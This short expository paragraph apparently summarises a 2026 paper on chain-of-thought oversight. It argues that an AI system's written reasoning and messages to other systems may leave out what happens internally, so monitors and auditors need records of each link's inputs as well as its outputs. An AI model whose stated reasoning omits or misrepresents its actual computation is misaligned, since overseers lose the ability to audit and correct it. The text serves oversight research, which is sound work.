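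Even when AI systems in a chain write to one another in plain English, their messages don't show what happens inside each system. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain that runs from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to a monitor, and argues that people can understand and audit the system at each link. To do so, they need a record of what each link received as well as what it wrote, because they can't tell from a clear and fluent message what its writer left out.
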